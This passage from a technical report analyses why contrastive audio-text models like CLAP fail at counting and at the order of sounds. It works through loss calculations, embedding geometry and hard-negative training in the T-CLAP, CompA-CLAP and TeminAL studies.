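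Errors by the judge may lower all these figures. *UNICBench* (2026) found that multimodal language models often miscount sounds even when the true number is small, and that conversation is harder for them than environmental sound. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) found a similar problem with Whisper, a speech recogniser, on speech with a known number of repetitions. Whisper returned nothing in 60 of 108 trials, and in the rest it typically found only a quarter of the repetitions. Another recogniser typically found all of them in the same audio. T2A-bench's judge also needs to be tested on clips with a known number of sounds.

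### A controlled test with two barks and four

A direct test of CLAP could use two recordings, one with two barks and one with four, and the captions "a dog barks twice" and "a dog barks four times". Pooling over time affects this pair differently from a pair that tests order. Divide a ten-second clip into ten equal parts, and suppose that a barking feature is 0.9 in each part with a bark and 0 elsewhere. With CNN14's pooling, the average plus the maximum, the results are:

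$$\text{two barks: }0.18+0.9=1.08\qquad\text{four barks: }0.36+0.9=1.26$$

Adding barks changes the pooled feature, unlike reversing two sounds, so the feature carries some information related to number. But two long barks that each fill two parts of the clip also give 1.26. In this simplified case, the feature measures the amount of barking rather than the number of barks.

A model that ignores number words might then produce scores like these invented ones:

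| | "A dog barks twice" | "A dog barks four times" |
|---|---|---|
| Recording with two barks | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Recording with four barks | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The model scores the "twice" caption higher for both recordings, and the recording with more barking higher for both captions. It therefore gets half of the caption choices and half of the recording choices right. The correct pairings and the incorrect pairings each total 1.05, so $d\cdot e$, the measure derived above for CompA, is zero. A test that used only the two-bark recording would have shown 100% accuracy on caption choice.

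A positive $d\cdot e$ would not yet prove that the model counts, because it might link "four times" with a lot of barking. A third recording can separate the two explanations:

| Recording | Number of barks | Length of each bark | Total barking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| B | 4 | 0.2 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| C | 2 | 0.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

A model that counts barks should match the captions correctly both when comparing A with B and when comparing C with B. A model that responds to the total amount of barking can distinguish only A from B, and one that responds to the length of each bark can distinguish only C from B. Fu and colleagues used the same principle in their image test, varying the number of objects independently of their size and arrangement. Judging duration is a different ability, which ReasonAudio tests separately.

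Other features of the recordings and captions need similar control:

- All clips should have the same length and background, with barks that don't overlap. *AudioICL-Bench* (2026), a test for audio language models, places one to eight percussive sounds on a silent background and has a harder version with animal sounds added.
- Four identical barks contain twice the energy of two, a difference of 3 decibels. One set of recordings should keep each bark equally loud, and another should equalise the total energy.
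- Four barks take longer than two at the same spacing, and come faster if they have to fit into the same time. The test needs both versions.
- The barks should come from one dog, and the captions should count barks and not dogs. Only the number should differ between captions, so "two times" is a better match for "four times" than "twice" is.
- The model should first show that it recognises a bark, and human listeners should confirm the counts. According to *SonicBench* (2026), people judge up to three or four sounds quickly and accurately.
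- A control run should replace the recordings with noise. In BEANS-Next, the audio language model Qwen3-Omni scored 51.8 on multiple-choice questions about the number of calls with real recordings, and 54.2 with noise.

Recordings for a counting test are harder to choose because a dog that barks four times has also barked twice, so both "twice" and "four times" are true of the same clip. Writing "exactly two times" removes the ambiguity, but training captions probably seldom use that wording. A test could include captions with and without "exactly" and check whether the results agree.

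## Why the models ignore arrangement

The main explanations for these failures are the training captions, the contrastive loss, the way the encoder summarises a recording, and the geometry of the shared embedding space. More than one could be true, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and some of it comes only from research on images.

| Explanation | Claim | Tested on sound? |
|---|---|---|
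| Training captions | Too few captions make arrangement matter | Yes, for order: extra examples helped one of two models |
| Contrastive loss | Naming the right sounds already gives a low loss | Partly: adding mixtures with exchanged directions improved binding |
| Averaging over time | The audio embedding loses the order of events | Only together with other changes to the model |
| Shared cosine space | One vector per caption and recording can't represent arrangement | No: the proof concerns images, and tests on sound cover only related points |

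### Gaps in the training captions

A model can learn what "before" and "after" mean only from captions that use them. Wu and colleagues counted four order words and phrases in their 123,000 training captions.

| Word or phrase | Training captions | Is the sound named first also heard first? |
|---|---|---|
| before | 1,036 (0.8%) | yes |
| after | 1,071 (0.9%) | usually not |
| then | 8,177 (6.6%) | yes |
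| followed by | 8,321 (6.8%) | yes |

About 15% of the training captions state a sequence, assuming few contain more than one of the terms that mark order. At least 94% of those captions list the sounds in the order they occur. A model that always treated the order in the caption as the order of the sounds would seldom be wrong, so training would do little to teach it that "after" reverses the order.

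Other captions never had information about order. Wu and colleagues made 36,000 of their training pairs, nearly a third, by joining a clip's labels to its written description. No text encoder can recover which sound came first from a list such as "dog, car, speech". Cheng and Lerch point to a similar problem in music, where much of the training data pairs recordings with tags or short phrases.

Machine-written captions could supply the missing information about order or omit it too, depending on the captioning model. Wijngaard and colleagues generated short and long captions for samples that had none in their new collection of 1.48 billion audio samples. *Enhance Temporal Relations in Audio Captioning with Sound Event Detection* (2023) reports that an ordinary captioner tended to join sounds with "and" or "while" even when they occurred in sequence. The captioner described the sequence much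 more accurately when a sound detector supplied a tag for the order of the sounds. Captioners have improved since 2023, but a longer caption still isn't necessarily more informative about order.

The best evidence that data matters is the experiment with spliced recordings described earlier, in which 50,000 extra "before" and "after" pairs raised one model's score from near chance to about 68%. More data wasn't enough by itself, because the same pairs did not improve the pooled baseline. When Vasilakis and colleagues added true negative statements to music captions, their model likewise learned only weakly what was being negated.

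Timing information in the captions also helps a model locate sounds. For *TACOS*, 337 students marked the start and end of each sound in 12,358 recordings and described each sound in a sentence. The researchers trained one copy of a model further on these timed descriptions and another on a one-sentence summary of each recording. Training on the timed descriptions raised two standard measures of sound detection by 13.3 and 11.9 points, compared with 7.8 and 6.4 for the summaries. However, the copy trained on timed descriptions also used a different, frame-by-frame loss, so the captions may not account for the whole difference. The test also measured only how well the models detected when a single type of sound occurred, such as buzzing insects, and not whether they could tell which of two sounds came first.

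### What the contrastive loss rewards

Even a caption that states the order of events correctly does little to teach the model about order if the model can pick it out of the batch without using that information. The model usually can, because the other captions mostly mention other sounds. *FineLAP* (2026) still presents the loss described earlier as the basic CLAP loss.

A small invented batch shows what follows. It has four recordings with four captions:

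- a dog barks, then a car passes
- rain falls, then thunder rumbles
- a bell rings, then a crowd cheers
- a baby laughs, then a door slams

Suppose a model ignores order. It gives a caption and a recording a similarity of 0.5 if they contain the same sounds and 0.1 if they don't. With a temperature of 0.07, the right caption weighs $e^{(0.5-0.1)/0.07}\approx 303$ times as much as each wrong one. Its share of the total weight is therefore

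$$\frac{303}{303+1+1+1}\approx 0.990$$

and the loss is $-\ln 0.990\approx 0.010$. The shares are the same when each caption is compared with the four recordings, so this is the loss for the whole batch. A model that gave all four captions equal weight would have a loss of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. Ignoring order has already removed more than 99% of that, and a model that recognised order perfectly could reduce it by at most another 0.010.

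Now add a fifth pair, a recording of a car and then a dog with the caption "a car passes, then a dog barks". The order-blind model gives both dog-and-car captions a similarity of 0.5 with both dog-and-car recordings. For each of these recordings, the right caption's share falls to

$$\frac{303}{303+303+1+1+1}\approx 0.498$$

which gives a loss of 0.698. A model that scored the reversed caption slightly lower, at 0.4, would do much better.

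| Batch | Loss if the model ignores order | Loss if the reversed caption scores 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs with different sounds | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| The same four plus the reversed pair | 0.287 | 0.097 |

The loss can therefore penalise a model heavily for ignoring order, but only when the batch contains a reversed pair. Wu and colleagues used batches of 64. Suppose ten of their 123,000 captions mention the same two sounds as a given caption, in the opposite order. The chance that one of them is in the same batch is about $63\times 10/123{,}000$, or 0.5%. When it is, ignoring order adds about $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ to the loss for that caption, so the average increase is under 0.004. In a batch of 768, the chance rises to about 6%. Larger batches should therefore help somewhat, unless the training set contains hardly any reversed pairs.

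*Audio-text Retrieval in Context* (2022) shows that a search model can find many recordings without using word order. One version of its model starts from the average of the caption's word vectors and the average of the audio features over time, so its text side resembles the toy model described earlier. It found the right recording in the first ten results for 74.4% of AudioCaps captions and 39.5% of Clotho captions. Another version first passed both sequences through an LSTM, a network that processes items in order, and scored 76.1% and 36.9%. Access to order thus brought a small gain on AudioCaps and a small loss on Clotho. The model used a different contrastive loss, which requires the right match to score higher than each wrong one by a fixed margin, but its wrong answers also came from the same batch.

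Seki and colleagues ran the most direct test on sound. Training with exchanged mixtures improved binding by 7 points, as the batch argument predicts. But their model was already well above chance without these mixtures, and the spliced "before" and "after" pairs also worked without deliberate reversals. The ordinary loss can therefore teach some arrangement if the recordings are suitable.

Another possible response is to change the loss. In *Dissecting Temporal Understanding in Text-to-Audio Retrieval*, Oncescu, Henriques and Koepke (2024) proposed a loss that encourages text-audio models to focus on the order of events. They also examined how well a search model handles the order of sounds in AudioCaps and Clotho, and built a synthetic dataset, SynCaps, for more controlled tests.

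Finer timing alone doesn't solve the problem of easy wrong answers. In *TACOS* training, the wrong descriptions for a frame come only from other recordings. If a recording contains a train horn and then a passing train, training never uses the description of the passing train as a wrong answer for the horn. Cheng and Lerch likewise suggest that the contrastive objective lets music models ignore word order without penalty, but they didn't test this.

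### What averaging over time discards

Averaging discards the order of the values it receives, but those values may already contain information about order. For example, a clip might have four segments, with a dog in the first two and a car in the last two. Suppose the encoder also has a transition feature, which is 1 when the current segment has a car and the previous one had a dog.

| | Dog, then car | Average | Car, then dog | Average |
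|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog feature | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Car feature | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Transition feature | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first two features have the same averages in both clips, but the third does not. An encoder can compute such a feature if it combines information from both sides of the transition before averaging. A convolutional network such as CNN14 does this only within a limited stretch of time, so it could miss the transition if a long silence separates the dog from the car. A transformer can combine information over much longer stretches, so an early bark could affect the features of every later moment.

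An encoder that can represent such features won't necessarily learn them. LAION-CLAP's audio encoder is a transformer, yet the model performed at chance on Cheng and Lerch's mirrored recordings. The LSTM in the 2022 search model also combined information over time before averaging, but it didn't consistently improve search. Training doesn't push an encoder to learn a transition feature unless that feature lowers the loss.

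Kaloga and Kodrasi tested something close to this with their left-to-right training. For search on both short and long recordings, pooling the trained features worked about as well as the full comparison, and they conclude that the benefits of this training survive pooling. That is plausible, but search is a poor test of order. Their evidence about individual frames is stronger. When they hid an event in 320 seconds of audio, their model located it for 7.6% of queries, compared with 6.1% for ordinary CLAP. Both models compared frames with text in the same way, so the difference came from the frame features learned in training.

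Pooling is also a poor explanation for failures other than order. Averaging may weaken a brief clap of thunder, but it doesn't give a clip with thunder the same embedding as one without it. The audio embedding can therefore contain all the information needed to judge "no thunder", and Kuan and Lee found that the problem with negation already appeared in the caption embeddings. Similarly, swapping instruments in Cheng and Lerch's captions moved the text embedding less than paraphrasing did, and audio pooling plays no part in computing those distances.

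So far, no experiment on sound has changed only the pooling. Wu and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it also changed other parts of the model.

### The argument that a shared cosine space must fail

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no embedding space of the kind used by CLIP, an image-text model, can represent basic content and also attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. If they are right, better data and better encoders can't fix a model that compares one vector per caption with one per image.

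A picture of a red car and a black ball illustrates the proof for binding. Here $i(\cdot)$ is the embedding of a picture and $t(\cdot)$ is the embedding of a text.

1. Every embedding has length 1, and the model compares embeddings by cosine similarity.
2. A picture of a car and a ball should score higher with "car" and "ball" than with any other object. Kang and colleagues look for the embedding that does this best, by maximising its similarity to the two objects minus its similarity to all others.
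3. They assume that the embeddings of all objects add up to roughly zero. The best embedding for the pair then points in the direction of $i(\text{car})+i(\text{ball})$.
4. A red car should be closer to a black car than to a ball, so adding a colour may move the car's embedding only slightly. They assume that "red" moves it in the direction of $t(\text{red})$, and moves the ball's embedding by the same amount.
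5. Adding the embeddings of the red car and the black ball gives, up to a change of length,

$$(1-\delta)\,\big(i(\text{car})+i(\text{ball})\big)+p\,t(\text{red})+q\,t(\text{black})$$

where $\delta$ is small, and $p$ and $q$ are the sizes of the shifts for the two colours. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum. The two pictures therefore have the same embedding, and no caption can distinguish them.

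The conclusion follows from these premises, but steps 3 and 4 assume more than they appear to. The sum in step 3 vanishes only if the objects are spread evenly enough to cancel out. Random directions alone don't ensure this, because the sum of $M$ random unit vectors has a typical length of $\sqrt{M}$. More importantly, the paper states its requirements as inequalities, such as a higher score for the right object than for a wrong one, but the proof replaces them with the single best position for each embedding. Many other positions also satisfy the inequalities, and some of them preserve binding.

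In a small example from music, each embedding has eight numbers: two for the instruments, two for the timbres and four for the combinations.

| | Guitar | Piano | Distorted | Clean | Distorted guitar | Clean piano | Clean guitar | Distorted piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted guitar and clean piano | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean guitar and distorted piano | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

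Scaled to length 1, the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.93. If recordings and captions both use this scheme, the right caption scores 1 and the swapped one 0.93. The scheme also meets the paper's inequalities for recognising objects and attributes. For instance, it places a distorted guitar closer to a clean guitar than to a piano. The proof fails because step 4 rules out the small component for each combination by assuming that the whole shift points towards the attribute's text embedding.

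The supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?* relaxes this assumption by adding random noise to the shift. In the simulation, the two pictures' embeddings still have a similarity close to 1. But they differ slightly, and random noise is a poor model of a component that consistently marks a particular combination.

An embedding can hold more of these components than it has dimensions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Martel and colleagues note that in 512 dimensions, the average cosine similarity between two random directions, ignoring the sign, is only about 0.035. Fifty instruments and fifty timbres make 2,500 combinations, more than the 512 or 1,024 dimensions of a typical CLAP model. Crowding that many components into the space could make binding less reliable without making it impossible.

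The proof for negation has the same weakness. Kang and colleagues derive that the best position for "not x" is exactly opposite x. Suppose the vectors for rain, thunder and a dog are spread evenly around a circle, so that any two have a similarity of −0.5. "No rain" then has a similarity of 0.5 to "thunder" but −0.5 to "no thunder", although many recordings contain neither rain nor thunder. Adding a dimension shared by all negated captions avoids this problem. If "no rain" is 0.6 times the opposite of rain plus 0.8 times the shared direction, its similarity is −0.6 to "rain", 0.3 to "thunder" and 0.46 to "no thunder". These values satisfy all three of the paper's requirements for negation.

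Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on a synthetic dataset, but it still scored 25.5% on a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%. A small network that rated the match between the finished caption and image embeddings scored 25.4%. A network that compares every word of the caption with every patch of the image scored 62.6% after training on the same kind of data. These results support comparing captions and images in more detail, but failure to learn spatial relations from one small dataset doesn't prove that a single vector can't represent them.

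The geometry isn't specific to pictures, so the argument applies to CLAP to the extent that its premises do. Those premises are no more certain for sound than for pictures. The waveforms of two simultaneous sounds add up, but an encoder transforms the mixture in many nonlinear steps, so the mixture's embedding need not be the sum of the separate embeddings. The paper also doesn't discuss order in time, which is only loosely analogous to spatial relations. Results on sound are evidence against strict impossibility, since Seki and colleagues' model usually matched sounds to directions with one embedding per recording. The proof is better understood as describing a simple additive space, which training may well tend to produce when nothing in the data or the loss requires more.

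### Information that the comparison misses

The model needs new encoders if each one loses arrangement, but a small correction might be enough if both preserve it in incompatible forms. The classifiers that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on CLIP's embeddings, described earlier, suggest the second case, though this evidence again comes from images.

An embedding can contain information about binding by accident, so high classifier accuracy needs a baseline. To get one, the researchers trained another pair of encoders only to detect which attributes were present. Classifiers on those embeddings were right 66% of the time for images and 85% for text, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP on the same set of rendered shapes. The gap for text is half the gap for images, so CLIP's 100% for text is less striking than it first appears.

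They then left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix $A$ that transforms the text embedding $t$ before the model compares it with the image embedding $i$:

$$s_A(i,t)=i\cdot At$$

The training used captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. The share of correct caption choices rose from 58% to 95% on the rendered shapes, and from 53% to 97% and 50% to 94% on two sets of coloured or textured animals. Since a matrix can only rearrange information that is already in the embedding, CLIP's text embedding must have contained the binding. For binding, these results contradict Kang and colleagues, who had said that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings would not give the space the properties it lacks.

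Before the matrix was applied, the directions that the classifiers used to identify an object's attribute in the image embedding had a similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20 to the corresponding directions in the text embedding. Afterwards, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.78. The two encoders had represented the same combinations in different directions, so a cosine comparison couldn't match them. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training gives no incentive to align these directions, which is the same explanation as the earlier batch argument. The matrix improved accuracy less on photographs with ordinary captions, from 63% to 69% on a test of attributes and from 62% to 74% on a test of swapped words.

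It is still unclear whether CLAP has the same problem, but two audio studies offer relevant evidence. In *COMET* (2026), Zhu, Gao and colleagues examined which parts of CLAP's embeddings contribute to the score. They looked for pairs of directions, one for text and one for audio, along which matching captions and recordings vary together. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, the first 100 pairs of directions accounted for 0.1931 of the 0.1937 that matching directions contributed to the score of a correct caption-recording pair. Searching with only these 100 pairs instead of the full embeddings slightly improved recall at 10, from 52.2% to 54.1% on Clotho and from 75.6% to 76.7% on AudioCaps.

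The strongest directions correspond to kinds of sound, such as speech, machinery, or traffic with birds. A caption in which traffic and birds sound at the same time has a value of 0.510 on the traffic-and-birds direction, while "A car drives away, birds chirp, followed by traffic sounds" has 0.499. On this direction, at least, it makes almost no difference whether the sounds happen together or in sequence.

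Based on the average lengths that Zhu and colleagues report, the remaining 924 directions hold roughly 17% of the variation in the text embeddings and 13% of that in the audio embeddings. The comparison barely uses these directions. They may contain information about order, or that information may be missing altogether, but the researchers didn't test for it.

Martel and colleagues provide a closer parallel to the CLIP result. They applied their predictors of reverberation and loudness, which had worked well on LAION-CLAP's audio embeddings, to the embeddings of written descriptions. The reverberation predictions for "slightly", "moderately" and "highly reverberant" were in the right order, at 0.82, 1.10 and 1.80 seconds, but the prediction for "cathedral" was lower than for "concert hall". The loudness predictions had no consistent order.

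CLAP's audio embedding therefore contains information about loudness, but in a form that its text embedding doesn't match. This example rests on a handful of descriptions, and it concerns the loudness of the whole clip, not the arrangement of the sounds in it.

The type of model also affects what the audio embedding keeps. In recordings of speech, a linear predictor using embeddings from Microsoft's 2022 CLAP model explained 54% of the variation in loudness, compared with 93% using embeddings from its 2023 successor. Both models use a contrastive loss, but they differ in audio encoder and training data, and Martel and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these two differences.

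To settle the question for order, a researcher could train a linear classifier to predict which instrument enters first from CLAP's audio embeddings of Cheng and Lerch's mirrored mixes, then test it on songs and instrument pairs left out of training. If the classifier succeeded, the embeddings would contain the order, and a correction like Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix would be worth trying. If both it and more flexible classifiers failed, the audio encoder would probably need to change.

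## Training on deliberately wrong captions

If ordinary batches almost never contain captions that list the right sounds in the wrong order, one remedy is to write such captions and add them to training as hard negatives. Three audio models from 2023 and 2024, T-CLAP, CompA-CLAP and TeminAL, use these negatives mainly to teach event order, and each beats ordinary CLAP on its own order test. The tests often resemble the training data, so it is less clear how much the models have learned about order in general.

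### What one wrong caption does to the loss

Take the four-caption batch from the previous section and its recording of a dog and then a car. A model that ignores order gives the right caption a score of 0.5 and the three others 0.1, and its loss for this recording is 0.010. Now add "a car passes, then a dog barks" as an extra wrong caption for this recording alone. With a temperature of 0.07, the loss depends on the extra caption's score:

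| Score of the reversed caption | Right caption's share of the weight | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.698 | 7.1 |
| 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 2.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.937 | 0.065 | 0.8 |

The slope is the rate at which the loss falls as the reversed caption's score falls. At 7.1, lowering that score by 0.01 cuts the loss by about 0.07. Adding the reversed caption also makes the loss fall faster as the right caption's score rises. The slope for that was 0.14 in the original batch and is now 7.2, about fifty times as steep. Both slopes shrink as the gap between the two captions' scores widens.

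Training also moves the recording's embedding. While the two captions have nearly equal weight, the recording's embedding moves along the difference between the caption embeddings, which is $d$ in the CompA derivation, so whatever the captions have in common cancels out. If the captions were embedded by averaging word vectors, as in the toy example, $d$ would be zero and the hard negative would teach the model nothing.

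When only captions are added, the loss never compares the recording with a reversed recording, so it directly trains the model to choose between captions, but only indirectly to choose between recordings. The added caption may also be wrong for every recording in the training set. If people write the right captions and a language model writes the wrong ones, the model being trained can then lower its loss by recognising the language model's style, without using the audio. Spatial-CLAP's exchanged mixtures avoid both problems because each caption is right for one recording and wrong for another.

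### T-CLAP

In *T-CLAP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) continued training LAION-CLAP with wrong captions from two sources. They joined clips from ESC-50 into 50,000 ten-second recordings and captioned each by linking the clips' labels with phrases such as "followed by". The wrong caption reverses the order of the labels. For AudioCaps and Clotho, a language model found the events in each human-written caption and rewrote it with the events in a different order.

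A separate loss compares each right caption with its wrong version:

$$L=L_c+0.5\,L_t\qquad\qquad L_t=-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot t_i}}{e^{a_i\cdot t_i}+e^{a_i\cdot \hat t_i}}$$

Here $L_c$ is the ordinary contrastive loss, and $a_i$, $t_i$ and $\hat t_i$ are the embeddings of the recording, its right caption and its wrong one. If the recording's similarity to the right caption exceeds its similarity to the wrong one by $g$, the recording contributes $\ln(1+e^{-g})$ to $L_t$, which is 0.693 at $g=0$ and 0.644 at $g=0.1$. The published formula has no temperature. A temperature of 0.07 would reduce the contribution at $g=0.1$ to 0.215. Without a temperature, and with embeddings of length 1, the contribution can't fall below 0.127, so training on $L_t$ keeps pushing $g$ higher.

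To preserve the model's search ability, Yuan and colleagues also trained it with $L_c$ on 1.9 million recordings with machine-written captions. They then tested whether it could pick the right caption over a wrong one, using wrong captions from all three sources, and whether it could pick the spliced ESC-50 recording with the sounds in the right order over one with them in the wrong order. Guessing scores 50% on both tests.

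| Model | Caption choice | Recording choice |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's CLAP | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| LAION-CLAP | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| T-CLAP | 87.2% | 72.0% |

The 72.0% is the more convincing result. Many of the caption choices pair a human-written caption with a language model's version, so a model could get them right by style alone. In training, many of the rewritten captions used "first" or joined events with commas. The model overfitted to these patterns, so Yuan and colleagues added the spliced recordings. When the model chooses between recordings, the caption stays the same, so its style can't reveal the answer. Yuan and colleagues kept the test clips out of training, but the test recordings still come from the same 50 classes as the training recordings, and their captions were built in the same way.

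They also used the model in AudioLDM, a text-to-audio generator that receives its prompt as a CLAP embedding. They trained copies with different CLAP models for 500,000 steps each and asked people to rate the output. Replacing LAION-CLAP with T-CLAP raised the average rating for correct timing from 2.8 to 3.8, but the rating for overall quality only from 3.5 to 3.7. This is good evidence that T-CLAP's caption embeddings contain usable information about order, because recognising a language model's style wouldn't help a generator put sounds in the right order. But the paper doesn't give the number of listeners or a margin of error for the ratings.

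No experiment in the paper separates the effect of the wrong captions from that of the extra training data. The 1.9 million new recordings may account for some of the improvement, particularly in ordinary search.

### CompA-CLAP

Ghosh and colleagues first trained their own, stronger CLAP model on about 661,000 audio-text pairs, using a larger text encoder, Flan-T5. They then trained the model further in two stages.

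The first stage uses about 100,000 recordings with several events. Most come from the part of AudioSet that labels the start and end of each sound. GPT-4 turned these labels into captions, and two people corrected them. GPT-4 also wrote three wrong versions of each caption by reordering the events, changing the connecting word or swapping who does what. The loss for recording $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{a_i\cdot t_j/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{3}e^{a_i\cdot t_{ik}^{\text{hard}}/\tau}}$$

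The first sum in the denominator covers the ordinary captions in the batch, and the second covers the recording's own three wrong captions, which aren't used in the loss for other recordings. The caption-to-recording loss is the ordinary one, with no reversed recordings.

GPT-4 had to write wrong captions that were still plausible. An older grammar-based tool that Ghosh and colleagues tried produced phrases like "An infant train as a crying is talking", which a model can reject from the text alone.

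However, some of the captions GPT-4 wrote to be wrong are true. One original caption describes static "joined with a constant clicking", and two of its three supposedly wrong versions also describe the static and clicking as occurring together. In another published example, GPT-4 changed "Wood thumping then clanking followed by metal snapping" to metal snapping "after wood thumping and clanking", which describes the same order. Training on such pairs teaches the model that "B after A" is false when "A, then B" is true.

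The second stage needs no existing recordings of several events. Ghosh and colleagues cut about 500,000 single sounds out of AudioSet, and GPT-4 proposed plausible scenes with up to four of them. A program then joined or overlaid the sounds to make about 251,000 recordings. In one scene, a hammer and a jet engine sound together and a crackle follows. Templates generate up to seven true captions and seven false ones for each recording. For this scene they include, in slightly different words:

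| True | False |
|---|---|
| A hammer with a jet engine, followed by a crackle | A hammer with a crackle, followed by a jet engine |
| A jet engine followed by a crackle | A crackle followed by a jet engine |
| A hammer with a jet engine | A hammer followed by a jet engine |

The true captions include partial descriptions, so the model can learn one relation at a time. The loss averages over them:

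$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{K^+}\sum_{k=1}^{K^+}\frac{a_i\cdot t_{ik}^{+}}{\tau}+\log\left(\sum_{j}e^{a_i\cdot t_j/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K^-}e^{a_i\cdot t_{ik}^{-}/\tau}\right)$$

where $t_{ik}^{+}$ and $t_{ik}^{-}$ are the embeddings of the $K^+$ true and $K^-$ false captions.

The table shows the results on the CompA benchmark in per cent.

| Model | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attributes: text | Attributes: audio | Attributes: group |
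|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own CLAP | 33.8 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 42.4 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| With the first stage only | 38.0 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 19.6 | 13.0 |
| With the second stage only | 36.3 | 31.5 | 20.2 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 11.4 |
| CompA-CLAP, both stages | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 |

Each stage alone nearly doubles the group score for order, and the two together nearly triple it. Each stage alone lowers the group score for attributes, while the two together raise it from 14.8% to 15.1%. That gain is less than one item out of 200, and the score is still below the 16.7% expected from random scores.

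On order, the text score rose by 7 points and the audio score by 20, even though the training added wrong captions and no wrong recordings. The CompA derivation suggests an explanation. $d\cdot e$ has to outweigh the caption preference for the text score, but the recording preference for the audio score. If training moves the two captions' embeddings apart, $d$ gets longer, which increases both $d\cdot e$ and the caption preference, but not the recording preference. The audio score can therefore rise a lot while the text score hardly moves. Ghosh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

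It also means that the overall score of 33.9% can't prove that the model detects order, since a model that doesn't could score up to about 50% if its preferences were weak enough. The results for particular sounds are more telling:

| Sounds in the order items | Text | Audio | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and bells | 77.1% | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| Speech and land animals | 71.2% | 68.4% | 63.8% |
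| Speech and other human sounds | 21.2% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Video game sound and plop | 16.2% | 8.2% | 6.2% |

The group scores for bells and animals are well above 50%, so the model seems to match order on those items, though the paper doesn't say how many items each row contains. The model does badly when the two sounds are alike or rare in the training data. This may also explain the attribute results, because human sounds dominate that set. Another reason may be that neither stage pairs a laughing baby and a crying woman with a recording of a crying baby and a laughing woman.

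### TeminAL

Sinha, Migozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Enhancement of Contrastive Audio-Language Models*, used far less data and computing power. They trained about a tenth of the parameters of Microsoft's CLAP for 14 hours on one consumer graphics card. They call their method TeminAL and the resulting model T-CLAP. This report uses TeminAL for both, because Yuan and colleagues' unrelated model is also called T-CLAP.

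They argue that a model must detect that a recording contains two sounds before it can learn their order. Stage A therefore contrasts single sounds with spliced pairs, using captions of the form "single sound of ..." and "combined sound of ... and ...". Stage B teaches how the two sounds relate in time. The 50 classes of ESC-50 give $50\times 49=2{,}450$ ordered pairs, and each appears with "before", "after" and "while", which makes 7,350 examples.

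A batch in stage B contains recordings in the original order, in reverse and with the sounds overlaid, together with the captions for all three. For a recording $a$ in the original order and its caption $c$, the loss is, in simplified form,

$$-\log\frac{e^{a\cdot c}}{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{original}}e^{a\cdot c'}+\alpha\sum_{\text{reversed}}e^{a\cdot c'}+\alpha\sum_{\text{overlaid}}e^{a\cdot c'}}$$

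where $c'$ runs over the captions of each kind and $\alpha$ is 0 or 1. With $\alpha=1$, the reversed and overlaid captions count as wrong answers. The loss also works in the other direction, with reversed and overlaid recordings as wrong answers for a caption. TeminAL thus avoids both gaps of caption-only training, since each caption is also right for some recording.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the hard negatives but leaves the data and both stages unchanged. With this setting, the model scored 34.2% when choosing between "X before Y", "Y before X" and "X while Y", against 33.3% for guessing. With $\alpha=1$ it scored 54.6%. This is the clearest evidence from the three models that the hard negatives matter as well as the spliced recordings. Wu and colleagues' Transformer version did learn something from spliced pairs alone, but it used 50,000 of them and a different architecture.

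Sinha and colleagues compared TeminAL with other models on a series of increasingly difficult tasks:

| Task | Microsoft's CLAP | CompA-CLAP | TeminAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a single sound | 81.2% | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| Name both sounds in a spliced recording | 9.6% | 18.4% | 46.8% |
| Choose between "before" and "while" captions | 33.3% | 54.5% | 54.6% |
| The same, with absent sounds among the options | 2.4% | 48.7% | 46.2% |
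| Choose between captions in an unseen form | 26% | 36.8% | 32.5% |

TeminAL's advantage is in detecting both sounds. It is unclear how much stage A contributes to this, because the score without stage A is 12.2% in one of the paper's tables and 32.2% in another.

The unseen wording describes each sound's position in a separate sentence, such as "The first sound is [dog]" or "The second sound is [dog]". Each recording has four such captions, and the model must pick the two true ones. TeminAL beat the original CLAP by 21 points on the familiar wording but by only 6 on the unseen wording, where CompA-CLAP did better than TeminAL.

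Even the meaning of 32.5% is unclear. The paper describes half credit for one right caption, in which case random picks would score 50%:

$$\tfrac16\times 1+\tfrac46\times\tfrac12+\tfrac16\times 0=\tfrac12$$

If a model earns credit only when both its picks are right, random picks would score 16.7%. All three models score between these levels. Sinha and colleagues conclude from the harder tasks that TeminAL doesn't have a general understanding of time beyond ESC-50.

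### Order or templates?

A model could do well on these tests by learning to recognize the particular edits used to make its training captions wrong. This risk is higher when the test captions were edited in similar ways.

| Model | Wrong captions in training | Main order test | How different is the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-CLAP | Reversed ESC-50 labels; captions reordered by a language model | The same edits on held-out recordings | Hardly |
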